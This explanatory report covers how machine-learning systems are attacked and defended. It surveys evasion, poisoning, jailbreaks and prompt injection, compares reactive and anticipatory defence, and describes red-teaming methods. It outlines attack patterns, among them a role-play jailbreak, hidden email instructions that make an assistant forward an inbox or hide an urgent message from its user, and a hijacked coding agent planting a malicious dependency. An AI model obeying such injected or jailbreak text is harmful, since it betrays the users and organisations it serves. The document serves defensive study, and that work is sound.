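# Anticipatory and reactive security for machine-learning systems

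## How machine-learning systems are attacked, and two ways to defend them

A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. To build a spam filter this way, engineers collect emails that people have labelled as spam or legitimate and run a learning algorithm on them. The algorithm adjusts a set of numbers, called parameters, until the program's output matches the labels as often as possible. The result is a trained model, a fixed function that takes an input (an email, a photograph, a question to a chatbot) and returns an output (a label, a score, a passage of text). A model that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate, is called a classifier.

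Some people profit when a model makes a mistake, such as a spammer whose advertisement gets past a filter or a thief who gets a face-recognition lock to open. The field of adversarial machine learning studies how attackers cause such mistakes and how to defend against them. Reactive security changes the defence after an attack has appeared. Anticipatory security, which much of the literature calls proactive, builds the defence against attacks that the designer expects but has not yet seen in use.

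### Why ordinary testing misses attackers

Engineers normally test a model on examples they kept out of its training. In k-fold cross-validation, they split the data into k parts, train on all but one, test on the remaining part, and repeat until they have tested on every part. The average score predicts future performance only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the collected data. Statisticians call this the stationarity assumption. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, point out that an adaptive attacker deliberately violates it, in ways the designer can hardly predict. Ordinary language also changes over the years, but a spammer looks specifically for changes that the filter handles badly. A score of 99% on held-back emails may therefore be a poor predictor of how well the filter will handle next month's spam.

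A simple spam filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in an email, and blocks the email if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose "cheap" and "pills" each weigh 3 and the threshold is 5. An email with both words scores 6, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer misspells "cheap", the filter has no weight for the new string, the total falls to 3, and the email gets through, still readable to a human. Adding innocent words with negative weights also lowers the total. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the first research on such attacks to 2004. Those attacks changed the words with the largest weights first, so that a few edits were enough and the message stayed readable.

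### Four kinds of attack

The misspelled email is an example of evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that a trained model produces the wrong output. Evasion also works on images. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, mentions altered images that led vision systems to classify stop signs as speed limit signs.

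In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data from which the model learns. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) describes such an attack on a face-recognition login. The system stored the average of five face images for each user. To keep up with changes in people's looks, it recomputed that average from the latest five images that had matched it closely. An attacker could show the camera a series of fake faces, such as printed photographs, each similar enough to the stored average to trigger an update and each pulling the average towards her own face. About halfway through the series, she had a high chance of entering the account, and the victim was increasingly locked out. The published curves cover only one attacker and one victim, so they show that the attack can work but not how often it would.

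The other two attacks target language models, which produce text in reply to text. A jailbreak is an input a user gives such a model to make it produce what its developer forbids. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to play a character who has no rules, then ask the character the forbidden question. "Do Anything Now", which SecurityWeek mentions in its coverage of the NIST catalogue, is a famous jailbreak of this type.

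The user is usually innocent in a prompt injection attack. For example, someone asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The model receives the request and the email as one stream of text, and it may carry out the stranger's instruction. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection, because they also use "prompt injection" for instructions that users type themselves. Limiting the term to the indirect kind is more useful for a defender, since it distinguishes hostile users from malicious content in documents.

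Evasion, jailbreaks and prompt injection work through the trained model's input and leave the model unchanged. Poisoning changes the model itself, so the damage remains after the attack ends.

### Measuring an attack and a defence

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker achieves their goal. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the defence wrongly flags. Neither rate means much without the other, because a filter that blocks all email has an attack success rate of zero but a false-positive rate of 100%.

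Suppose a tester sends a filter 1,000 harmless emails and 200 spam emails (20 messages, each in ten disguises). The filter blocks 10 of the harmless emails, a false-positive rate of 1%, and lets 10 of the spam emails through. Counted by attempts, the attack success rate is 10 out of 200, or 5%. But if those 10 emails carry ten different messages, the spammer has delivered half of the 20 messages, so the rate counted by test cases is 50%. Both rates are correct, but confusing them produces a tenfold error.

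The tester in this example wrote the 200 emails without regard to the filter, which makes them a static test set. An adaptive attack is one designed or optimised against the particular defence it faces. Suppose a spammer probes the filter, learns which disguises it misses, and rewrites the 200 emails so that 120 get through. The success rate by attempts has risen from 5% to 60%, although the filter and its 1% false-positive rate have not changed.

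Biggio and Roli recount a real case in which the first impression and the later one differed even more. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. The most aggressive evasion they could think of worked on 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that the detector was hard to evade because it was nonlinear, meaning that it did more than add up weights, which would make it hard for an attacker to work out which features to change. Biggio and Roli's group saw that an attacker could work this out from the gradient of the detector's score, which shows how to change the features slightly to lower the score fastest. The attacker can repeat these small changes until the file passes as harmless. Šrndić and Laskov later used this attack and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all, so their earlier figure was accurate only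 for the weaker attack they had tried first.

### The two cycles

Biggio and Roli describe the contest between attackers and designers as an arms race that can run in either of two cycles.

In the reactive cycle, the attacker first studies the system, devises an attack and uses it. The designer then examines the attack samples and repairs the system, typically by retraining it on them or adding new features. Roli and colleagues give the example of a spammer who writes "che4p" for "cheap". The designer retrains the filter on the new spam, the filter learns a weight for "che4p", and the spammer switches to another spelling. The advantage is that the designer works only on attacks known to exist. The drawback is that somebody has to suffer each attack before the repair begins, and the repair may not help against the next one.

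In the anticipatory cycle, the designer acts as both attacker and defender before the system is released. The designer starts with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, then uses it to devise attacks, runs them against the system and measures the harm. If the harm is serious, the designer adds a countermeasure and repeats the cycle on the altered system, because an attacker may find a way past the countermeasure.

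In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) argue that anticipating attacks slows the reactive cycle. When the easy openings are closed, an attacker needs more time, skill and money to find others, and the system stays useful for longer with less human attention. This seems plausible, but they report no measurement of the delay. They also concede that a simulated attacker leaves out whatever the designer does not know about the real one, and that finding a weakness does not fix it. They considered how to build classifiers that are secure in general to be still an open problem. They also note that in certain abstract models a purely reactive learner can compete with a proactive one, which bears on how to divide effort between the two.

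### Image spam, 2005 to 2007

Image spam is the standard example of the reactive cycle. By the early 2000s, spam filters analyzed the text of emails, first with keyword lists and later with trained classifiers. Spammers misspelled telltale words and padded their messages with innocent ones. Then they put the message in an attached image, where the filters couldn't analyze it. Most email programs displayed the image automatically, and the body of the email held only meaningless filler.

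Biggio and Roli date image spam to 2005, though it became common a year later. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, counted the spam in their own mailboxes. Of about 21,000 spam emails that arrived between October 2004 and August 2005, 4% had images attached; between April and August 2006, the share was 25%. In a public archive of spam donated by users, the share rose less, from 9% in 2005 to 17% in the first half of 2006.

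Designers responded in two ways. They computed a signature of each known spam image, a short code that identifies the file, and blocked any image with the same code. They also used optical character recognition (OCR) to extract the text from a picture so that the filter could treat it like any other text. Spammers responded quickly. Edge (2006), in *Fighting image spam*, a news article from August of that year, describes several of these exchanges involving SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter. Its developers released an add-on that looked for forbidden words in the extracted text. Spammers were misspelling words inside the pictures too, so the developers added approximate matching. Spammers then put a light "snow" of random dots behind the letters, which confuses OCR but hardly bothers a human reader, and the developers began removing small specks before extracting the text. Edge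 inferred that spammers were testing their messages on SpamAssassin before sending them. Anyone could download the filter, so spammers could make their attacks adaptive.

Random noise also defeated the signatures, since a slightly different picture yields a different code. In *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection*, Wang, Josephson and colleagues (2007) proposed a fix that was still reactive. Existing filters catch some spam images, and the system then searches incoming mail for near copies of them. Other researchers stopped trying to read the words and trained classifiers on visual features of the whole picture to tell spam images from the photographs and charts in legitimate email.

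Image spam then declined. Biggio and colleagues say the visual classifiers may have helped, but images also took longer to generate than text and more bandwidth to send, so spammers could send fewer of them. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a good defence can work by increasing the resources spammers need. Biggio and colleagues suggest that if the race had continued, spammers might have imitated the visual features of legitimate images. This would have required more colours and elements, and therefore larger files and even more resources per message.

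### Joining the cycles

A designer can use both cycles. Roli and colleagues present simulation as a complement to reaction, and image spam shows why each needs the other. Fumera and colleagues foresaw this kind of noise but misjudged how soon it would matter. They wrote that spammers would probably try uneven backgrounds, or distortions like those in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. They had seen no such images and did not consider the matter an immediate concern. Their article appeared in December 2006, four months after Edge had reported the snow.

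A simulation is better grounded when it starts from an attack that has already appeared. In *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007) wrote a program to reproduce three ways of disguising text that they had observed in real spam, at ten strengths, up to the most severe that a person could still read. They attached the resulting pictures to 1,779 real spam emails and ran SpamAssassin on them. SpamAssassin's OCR add-on caught every undisguised picture. At full strength, it caught none of the pictures with two of the disguises and about 66% of those with the third.

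The complete filter held up far better. In its strongest configuration, it still caught between 75% and 90% of the emails whose pictures had fooled the OCR add-on, because other rules covered other features, such as the text of the email and whether the sender was on a blacklist. An attack that always defeats one component can therefore succeed much less often against the whole system. However, the experimenters tuned the disguises to defeat OCR and did not try to get past the other rules at the same time, as an adaptive spammer might. They also measured only how much spam the filter caught, not how much legitimate mail it blocked.

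The add-on recognised only about a quarter of the images that spammers had actually sent, and it raised the complete filter's detection rate by just 6 percentage points. Biggio and colleagues concluded that a filter should look for the disguise itself in disguised images instead of trying to read them better. They reasoned that a filter should take the spammer's actions into account.

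## Deciding how much to prepare and how much to react

Few organisations can fix every weakness in their systems, so they must choose which ones to work on and whether to do so before or after an attack. Security managers have traditionally favoured preparation. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, challenged that view with a mathematical model in which a defender who only reacts does almost as well as one who plans with full knowledge of the system. Their result depends on conditions that machine-learning systems often don't meet, and knowing those conditions is probably more useful to a defender than the result itself.

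### The case for each

Preparation matters most where a single attack would be ruinous. If a hidden instruction makes an email assistant send a company's payroll file to a stranger, engineers may repair the assistant the same afternoon, but the stranger will still have the file. Barth and colleagues accept that reactive approaches are ill-suited to catastrophic attacks, because there is no "next round" in which defenders could use what they learned.

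One argument for reacting to attacks is that preparing for them can waste money. Suppose a software company finds five equally severe flaws in its product. If it plans ahead, it has no reason to favour any of them, so it spends equally on all five. If attackers only ever exploit one, four-fifths of that money is wasted. A company that waits can spend on the flaw that attackers use.

Preparation also requires a guess about what attackers want, and a wrong guess can badly weaken the defence. Barth and colleagues give an example with two targets, worth 1 and 10 to the attacker, and a defence budget of 9. If the defender thinks the attacker wants the largest profit, the best plan puts all 9 on the richer target, so that either target yields a profit of 1. But an attacker who wants the best return on each unit spent will choose the other target, which costs nothing to attack. If the defender had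 planned for that attacker, a different split would have limited the return to about 1.2. A reactive defender doesn't need to guess what the attacker wants and only watches which target the attacker chooses.

### A defender who only reacts

Barth and colleagues represent a system as an attack graph. Each point is a state of the system, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step the attacker can take from one state to another. An attack is a path through the graph from a fixed starting point. Each point has a reward, which is how much reaching it is worth to the attacker.

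The defender divides a fixed budget among the edges. Each edge has an attack surface, which measures how hard it is to defend. Barth and colleagues compare it to the width of a hallway that the defender is blocking with bricks, since a wider hallway needs more bricks for a wall of the same height. The attacker's cost of using an edge is the budget the defender has given it divided by its attack surface, and the cost of an attack is the sum of these costs along its path. The return on attack is the total reward divided by the total cost.

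Suppose the defender spends 6 units protecting the step into a web server, with an attack surface of 2, and 4 units protecting the step from there into a database, with an attack surface of 1. Reaching the database costs the attacker 6/2 + 4/1 = 7. If the web server is worth 2 and the database 12, the attacker gains 14, a return of 14/7 = 2. An attacker who stops at the web server gains 2 at a cost of 3, a return of about 0.67.

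Spending in this model makes an attack more expensive but never impossible. This assumption poorly describes a single patch for a single bug, which does nothing until it is finished and then closes the hole. Barth and colleagues defend the assumption as a manager's view, in which many small fixes together gradually raise the attacker's costs.

In each round of the game, the defender divides the budget, the attacker sees the division and picks any path, and the defender then learns which path it was. The attacker need not be rational. The reactive defender starts without knowing the rewards or even which edges exist, and discovers an edge only when an attack uses it.

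After each attack, the defender raises the weight of every edge on the attacked path and allocates the budget in proportion to the weights. An update factor between 0 and 1 controls how much the weights rise. For an edge with an attack surface of 1, each attack divides the weight by the factor, so a factor of 0.5 doubles it. Edges with larger surfaces gain less. A factor near 0 shifts almost the whole budget to the edges just attacked, while a factor near 1 barely changes the allocation.

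In a simple example, three paths, A, B and C, are each a single edge with an attack surface of 1, and the factor stays at 0.5. The attacker strikes A twice, then B. The first attack on A costs the attacker nothing because the defender has not yet discovered any edge to defend. The defender then puts the whole budget on A, so the second attack on A costs the attacker the full amount. The attack on B costs nothing. A now has a weight of 4 and B a weight of 2, so the budget is split 2/3 on A, 1/3 on B and 0 on C, and the first attack on C will also cost nothing. After an attack on C, the split becomes 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

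### How close reaction comes to the best fixed defence

The attacker's profit is reward minus cost. A given attack earns the same reward under any defence, so two defences differ only in how much they make the attacker pay. Barth and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of attacks and any fixed division of the budget, the attacker's average profit per round against the reactive rule exceeds the average profit against the fixed division by at most

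K × √(ln n / 2T) + K × (ln n + r) / T

where K is the budget, n the number of edges, T the number of rounds and r the average of 1 divided by each attack surface. The theorem uses an update factor that moves towards 1 as attacks accumulate. With 20 known edges, it is about 0.80 after 100 attacks and 0.98 after 10,000.

With a budget of 100, 20 edges and every attack surface equal to 1, the bound is 12.2 + 4.0, or about 16.2, after 100 rounds and about 1.3 after 10,000. The bound shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the reactive defence costs attackers at least nearly as much as any fixed plan would have.

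The 16.2 bound is more useful when attacks are concentrated on a few edges. If the attacker uses the same single edge every time, the best fixed plan puts all 100 units there and charges 100 per attack, so the reactive defender is guaranteed to charge at least 83.8 on average. But if attacks are spread evenly over 20 separate edges, the best fixed plan charges only 5 per attack. No defence can fall short of that by more than 5, so a guarantee of "at most 16.2 worse" adds no information. In this case, the bound becomes informative only after about 750 attacks.

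Barth and colleagues prove a similar result for the return on attack. Given enough rounds, the attacker's return against the reactive rule is at most 1 + α times the return against the best fixed defence, for any positive α the defender chooses. If all 20 edges lead out of the starting point and each has a surface of 1, their formula guarantees a return within 10% of that against the best fixed defence only after about 12 million attacks. The rule may do well much sooner, but a company that sees a few dozen serious attacks a year can't rely on the guarantee.

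Their lower bound shows that no reactive rule can remove the gap. Suppose two edges have equal surfaces, the defender has a budget of 1, and the attacker tosses a coin to choose between them. Past attacks predict nothing, so every reactive defender costs the attacker half a unit per attack on average, or 50 units over 100 attacks. By chance, the attacker will usually choose one edge more often, about 54 times in 100. A fixed plan that happened to put the whole budget on that edge would have cost the attacker 54 units. Over 10,000 attacks, the figures are 5,000 and about 5,040, so the advantage of foresight shrinks in relative terms but never reaches zero.

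The benchmark throughout is the best *fixed* defence, chosen by an imaginary planner who knows the whole system. That knowledge makes the planner hard for a reactive defender to match, though less so because the planner can never change the plan. Real security teams that prepare also revise their plans. Barth and colleagues report that their result extends to a planner who moves the budget a fixed number of times, but this does not cover a team that simulates attacks every week and acts on what it finds.

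Three further conditions matter in practice. The defender must see each attack, because the rule works from the attack record. Each attack must be survivable, because the guarantee concerns averages over many rounds and does not help a company that an early attack puts out of business. The defender must also be able to move the budget freely. Barth and colleagues imagine a manager who reassigns staff from firewalls to databases at little cost, but money already spent on a two-year hardware contract cannot be moved this way.

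### What changes when the system is a learned model

In the attack graph, budget spent on one edge defends only that edge, but repairing a learned model against one attack usually changes how it handles other inputs too. When a designer retrains a spam filter on emails containing "che4p", the new weights apply to every email the filter handles afterwards. The theorem does not account for these wider effects. Reaction may work better than the theorem guarantees if the retraining also stops related disguises that nobody has tried yet, or worse if it blocks legitimate mail or weakens an older defence.

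Unseen attacks are a more serious problem. A successful evasion is by definition an input that the model accepted as normal, and the victim of a prompt injection may never learn that a file was stolen. Suppose attackers use paths A and B ten times each, and the defender notices all ten attacks on A but only two on B. With an update factor of 0.5, the weights are 1,024 for A and 4 for B, so the rule gives B only 0.4% of the budget, even though its attacks were harder to see.

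In the model, the defender also gets a turn after every attack. But an attacker who finds a working jailbreak can publish it, and thousands of people may use it before the developer has changed anything. The harm then depends mainly on how long the old defence stays in place.

*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) describes preparation as a way to lengthen the time an attacker needs to degrade the model, and reaction as a way to shorten the time the defender needs to notice and repair the damage.

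Suppose attackers take 30 days to break each version of a filter and the defender takes 10 days to notice and retrain. The filter is then broken for 10 days in every 40, or about 91 days a year. Either halving the repair time to 5 days or preparing well enough to double the attackers' time to 60 days cuts this to about 52 days. Faster repair leaves about ten five-day failures a year, while stronger preparation leaves about five ten-day failures. Shorter failures are safer if each further day does more harm than the last, but fewer failures are better if each one requires notifying customers and regulators.

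A defender can't always improve both times at once. Sethi and colleagues compared a restrictive classifier, which accepts only inputs very close to known legitimate examples, with an ordinary one that separates legitimate from malicious examples. They attacked both with a program that probes a classifier and builds new inputs from the probes that the classifier accepts. On artificial data with ten features, 4% of attack attempts succeeded against the restrictive classifier and 99% against the ordinary one. But an attacker who gets past a restrictive classifier has learned what legitimate data look like. The attacks' overlap with legitimate data, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.67 for the restrictive classifier and 0.10 for the ordinary one. Heavy overlap makes it hard to notice attacks or to retrain the classifier to stop them, because the features no longer distinguish malicious inputs from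 legitimate ones.

The tradeoff was worse on data from a CAPTCHA test, where the restrictive classifier let through 88% of attacks, compared with 99% for the ordinary one, but raised the overlap from 0.01 to 0.23. The comparison covers only three datasets, two of them artificial, and measures overlap rather than repair time. Still, it gives designers a reason to consider how a model will fail, as well as how often, before choosing one.

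Sethi and colleagues suggest a form of preparation that makes later reaction easier. They trained the deployed classifier on half of the useful features and held the other half in reserve. Attacks on the deployed classifier still succeeded about 99% of the time on all five datasets. But when they ran the same attacks against a second classifier trained on the reserved features, only 32% to 67% succeeded, so the defender could fall back on that classifier. The approach reduced accuracy by up to 4.6 percentage points. The simulated attackers could probe only the deployed classifier, so these figures don't cover an attacker who guesses which features the defender has held back.

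### Limiting what a successful attack can do

A defender can also assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the harm they do. This helps with the hardest condition in Barth and colleagues' model, because it can make an otherwise ruinous attack survivable. Limiting damage is also a form of preparation, but it requires less foresight because the designer has to know what the system can do and needn't predict how an attacker will phrase an attack.

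The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommended this approach to prompt injection in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, warns against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the user's text to the database separately. A language model takes in everything as one stream of text, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

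He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who doesn't have them. He advises putting the main safeguards outside the model, in ordinary software that follows fixed rules. He distrusts filters that block known attack phrases, since an attacker can reword a phrase endlessly. He also recommends logging the model's use of tools, because failed calls may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

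The advice applies most strongly to agents, systems in which a language model plans and takes actions through other software. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre issued jointly with agencies of four other countries, notes that agents inherit the weaknesses of their underlying language model.

The oldest limit on damage is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. David C passes on a simple version for language models, that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what its owner would let the stranger do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker,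 so the employer uses separate software to cap refunds.

User confirmation is another common limit. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has a mode that makes users approve sensitive actions such as payments. Confirmation works only if people read what they approve. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that tired users will approve unsafe actions, and that some harm is hard for even alert users to spot. For example, a hijacked coding agent can add a line that requires a malicious package and wait for the programmer to install it, instead of downloading the package itself.

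Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a stricter design, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Before any untrusted text arrives, one language model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Ordinary software then runs the program. When a step involves untrusted text, the program passes the text to a second language model, which has no access to tools, and stores the answer in a variable that the first model can refer to but not read.

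Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate this with a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The program reads the calendar, has the isolated model format the entries, and emails the result to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, because both were settled before the program opened the calendar. It can still corrupt the text of the email, so the boss might get a false schedule.

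This protection makes the agent less useful. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that a plan in CaMeL cannot depend on what the tools return. The agent therefore cannot handle a request such as "do whatever is on my to-do list", where it has to see the list to know the next step. They report that CaMeL and a related design, Fides, lose up to 30% of task completion on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks.

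*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a system that labels all data by whether it is trustworthy and who may see it. Fixed rules then block any action that the labels do not permit. Unlike CaMeL, Fides lets the planning model read the contents of a variable when it must, but the agent can then no longer take certain actions. In AgentDojo, 152 injected attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without these rules, while none succeeded against any of the agents tested with the rules in force. Costa and colleagues reached zero after inspecting the benchmark's automatic verdicts and discarding some, including cases where an attack changed the wording of a reply but not the agent's actions, so an attacker could still mislead a reader.

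A score of zero against a static set of attacks would normally be suspect, but this protection comes from rules that apply however an attacker words the instruction, so rewording alone should not defeat it. The protection does not cover jailbreaks, and it depends on correct labels and rules and on a trustworthy user, planning model and tools.

The table gives the share of tasks that agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

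| Task group | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | Fides, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Fides recovers much of what an ordinary agent loses under the rules, except in travel, where the rules already permitted most of the necessary actions. The remaining loss is still large, at about 46 percentage points in banking and messaging. Costa and colleagues got better results with a stronger model, o1, so some of the loss comes from GPT-4o's trouble handling variables.

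Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons make the unprotected agent look better than it is, because many agents in real use must ask permission before any consequential action, and a fair test would count those interruptions. In AgentDojo, with the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed, and Fides needed about 19. When nobody was available to approve anything, the ordinary agent finished 24% of tasks and Fides 50%. A new version that takes the rules into account when planning finished 59%. No people took part in these tests, and the researchers assumed that a person would approve every harmless request and stop every attack. The results therefore show how many interruptions a design saves, but not how well tired users would judge the remaining requests.

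Agents that keep notes or files between requests need the limits to last as long as the data does. Otherwise an instruction in Monday's email could be stored and take effect during Thursday's task. *SPA* (2026) deals with this by keeping the labels attached to stored material when a later request uses it.

### A procedure for dividing the effort

Barth and colleagues' conditions and Sethi and colleagues' two times suggest an order for the defender's questions. No experiment has tested the whole procedure, but each step guards against a failure described above. The defender first lists everything the system can do, then considers each capability in turn.

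1. **Severity.** What is the worst that one successful attack could do? For a tool that a language model controls, David C's advice is to imagine the attacker using the tool directly. If the organisation could neither survive nor undo the result, it should remove the capability or limit it, and prepare for whatever risk is left. If the risk is still too great, it should not release that capability.
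2. **Observability.** Would anyone notice the attack, and how soon? If not, reaction has nothing to work from. The next money should go on logging and detection, and until those work the defender should rely on preparation and limits, even if each single attack looks minor.
3. **Speed of repair.** How many attacks could succeed before a repair takes effect, and what would they cost together? If the organisation can afford the total, it can react. If not, it should tighten the limit, shorten the delay or prepare more.

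Suppose a shop's customer-service agent can issue refunds of up to $20. If attackers could obtain 200 false refunds an hour and the shop needed six hours to notice and fix the fault, one attack would cost at most $24,000. A large shop might accept that loss and spend little on predicting the exact method attackers would use. If the limit were $500 per refund, the same attack could cost $600,000, and the shop should lower the limit or test the agent much harder before release.

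The defender can use past attacks to decide how to divide spending among the capabilities that pass all three questions, shifting money gradually instead of reacting only to the latest incident. Some of the budget should stay on paths that nobody has attacked, because the purely reactive rule gives them nothing.

Suppose the same agent can also look up customers' addresses. A stalker needs only one address, and fast repair is no use because the shop can't take the address back. The victim may never find out how it leaked. Before release, the shop should restrict the lookup tool to the logged-in customer's record and enforce the restriction in ordinary software that the language model cannot override.

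## Simulating attacks before release

The anticipatory cycle depends on simulated attacks, which defenders make on their own system or a copy of it. The work usually runs in this order:

1. List what the system must protect.
2. Write a threat model that states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.
3. Choose scenarios in which such an attacker could strike.
4. Build the attackers, which may be people or programs.
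5. Run them against a realistic copy of the system.
6. Score which attacks succeeded.
7. Rank the weaknesses by the harm they could do, repair them and test again.

### Writing the threat model

Suppose the shop's customer-service agent, which can issue refunds and look up addresses, also reads customers' emails. The shop wants to protect its money, its customers' addresses and its ability to answer honest customers. In Biggio and colleagues' terms, a false refund is an integrity violation, because the system accepts something it should reject. A leaked address is a privacy violation, and an attack that makes the agent useless to honest customers is an availability violation. The attacker's goal also includes whether she is after one particular customer or anyone at all.

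The attacker's knowledge can cover the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and any feedback from sending inputs and watching the results. Biggio and Roli call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system and black-box if she can only query it. They add that a black-box attacker still knows something about the system. For example, anyone attacking a program that recognises animals can guess that its developers trained it on pictures of animals. White-box tests show the worst case and are the safer choice when the designer isn't sure what will stay secret.

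An attacker's capability covers which inputs they can change, how many, and by how much. Some limits come from the attack itself, since spam has to stay readable and malware has to keep working after its author disguises it.

The shop might write: "The attacker wants a refund for an order she never placed. She knows which language model we use but not our instructions to it. She can put any text in an email but can't alter the order database." Test results then apply to that attacker, and the shop would need a separate threat model for a dishonest employee with database access.

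Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a public competition with an unusually explicit threat model. Each contestant controlled part of one outside source, such as an email or a web page. Contestants could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause. They could not see the full definitions of the agent's tools or follow up after the agent replied. Real attackers seldom know so much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks. That seems right with respect to information, but an attacker with more time than the competition's three weeks might still do better.

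### Choosing scenarios

A scenario for testing an agent consists of an ordinary task, a place where the attacker's text appears, a harmful action and a test of success. In one of the competition's 41 scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attack succeeds only if the assistant follows these instructions and its reply gives the user no hint that anything went wrong.

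A team that invents all its own scenarios tends to test what it already worries about. Catalogues of attacks help correct this. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains one called ATLAS, which sorts attacks on AI systems into tactics (the attacker's goal at each stage) and techniques (how the attacker pursues it), and includes case studies. It also grades techniques by the evidence behind them. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a "feasible" technique, for example, as one that has worked in a research setting. A defender short of time can use the grades to test well-established attacks first, but leaving out the "feasible" ones altogether would defeat the purpose of anticipatory security.

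The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by type of system, stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. This makes gaps in a test plan easier to spot. For instance, if the shop has considered only theft, it might find that prompt injection can also disrupt the agent's availability. A hidden instruction can make the agent do a long, pointless task before it answers, or forbid it to use its search tool. The taxonomy also describes malicious emails that make an assistant send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list.

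Catalogues of attack techniques go out of date quickly. ATLAS listed 66 techniques in September 2025 and 84 in November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project whose latest phase ended in April 2026 helped add or expand more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS now publishes updates monthly. The project also produced code that simulates prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and lets testers swap in different models.

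Much of this growth follows attacks that have already happened. When people began attacking OpenClaw, an open-source agent, MITRE (2026) matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques and looked for the steps that many attacks depended on. A catalogue cannot contain attacks that nobody has discovered or reported, or the peculiarities of a particular system, such as a shop's rule that a photograph of a broken vase is enough for a refund. The system's designers have to work those out themselves.

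### Building the attackers

People are the most flexible attackers. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. They beat every model at least once, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The $40,000 in prizes comes to about $4.60 per successful attack, not counting the organisers' time or the cost of running the models. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so the contestants had not run out of attacks when the competition ended.

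Some of the contestants' strategies worked across many scenarios and models. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks which beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, while the reverse did not hold. A defender with few human testers might therefore have them attack the most robust model available and reuse their attacks on the others. The testers' skill also matters, because a few contestants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

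Search programs generate many variations of an attack and keep the ones that work best. Dziemian and colleagues list several types, including genetic algorithms, which combine parts of successful attacks, and programs that repeatedly refine a failed attack. A search program needs only the system's outputs, but it may need a great many of them, and the attacks it finds tend to resemble the ones it started with.

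Gradient methods, like the attack that defeated the PDF detectors, can find weaknesses that no person would notice, such as sensitivity to a faint pattern of pixels. They require the model's parameters, but an attacker without them can train a substitute on similar data, attack that, and try the results on the real model. Biggio and Roli report that such attacks are highly likely to work on the real model too. Text is harder than images to attack with gradient methods, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount.

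In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a reward if it works, and gradually becomes more likely to repeat what earned rewards. An attacker trained this way can learn strategies that take many steps.

| Attacker | Access needed | Main cost | Weaknesses it tends to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Ordinary use of the system | Wages or prizes, and weeks of work | New kinds of deception, often reusable |
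| Search | The system's outputs, preferably with a score | Many queries | Variations on known attacks |
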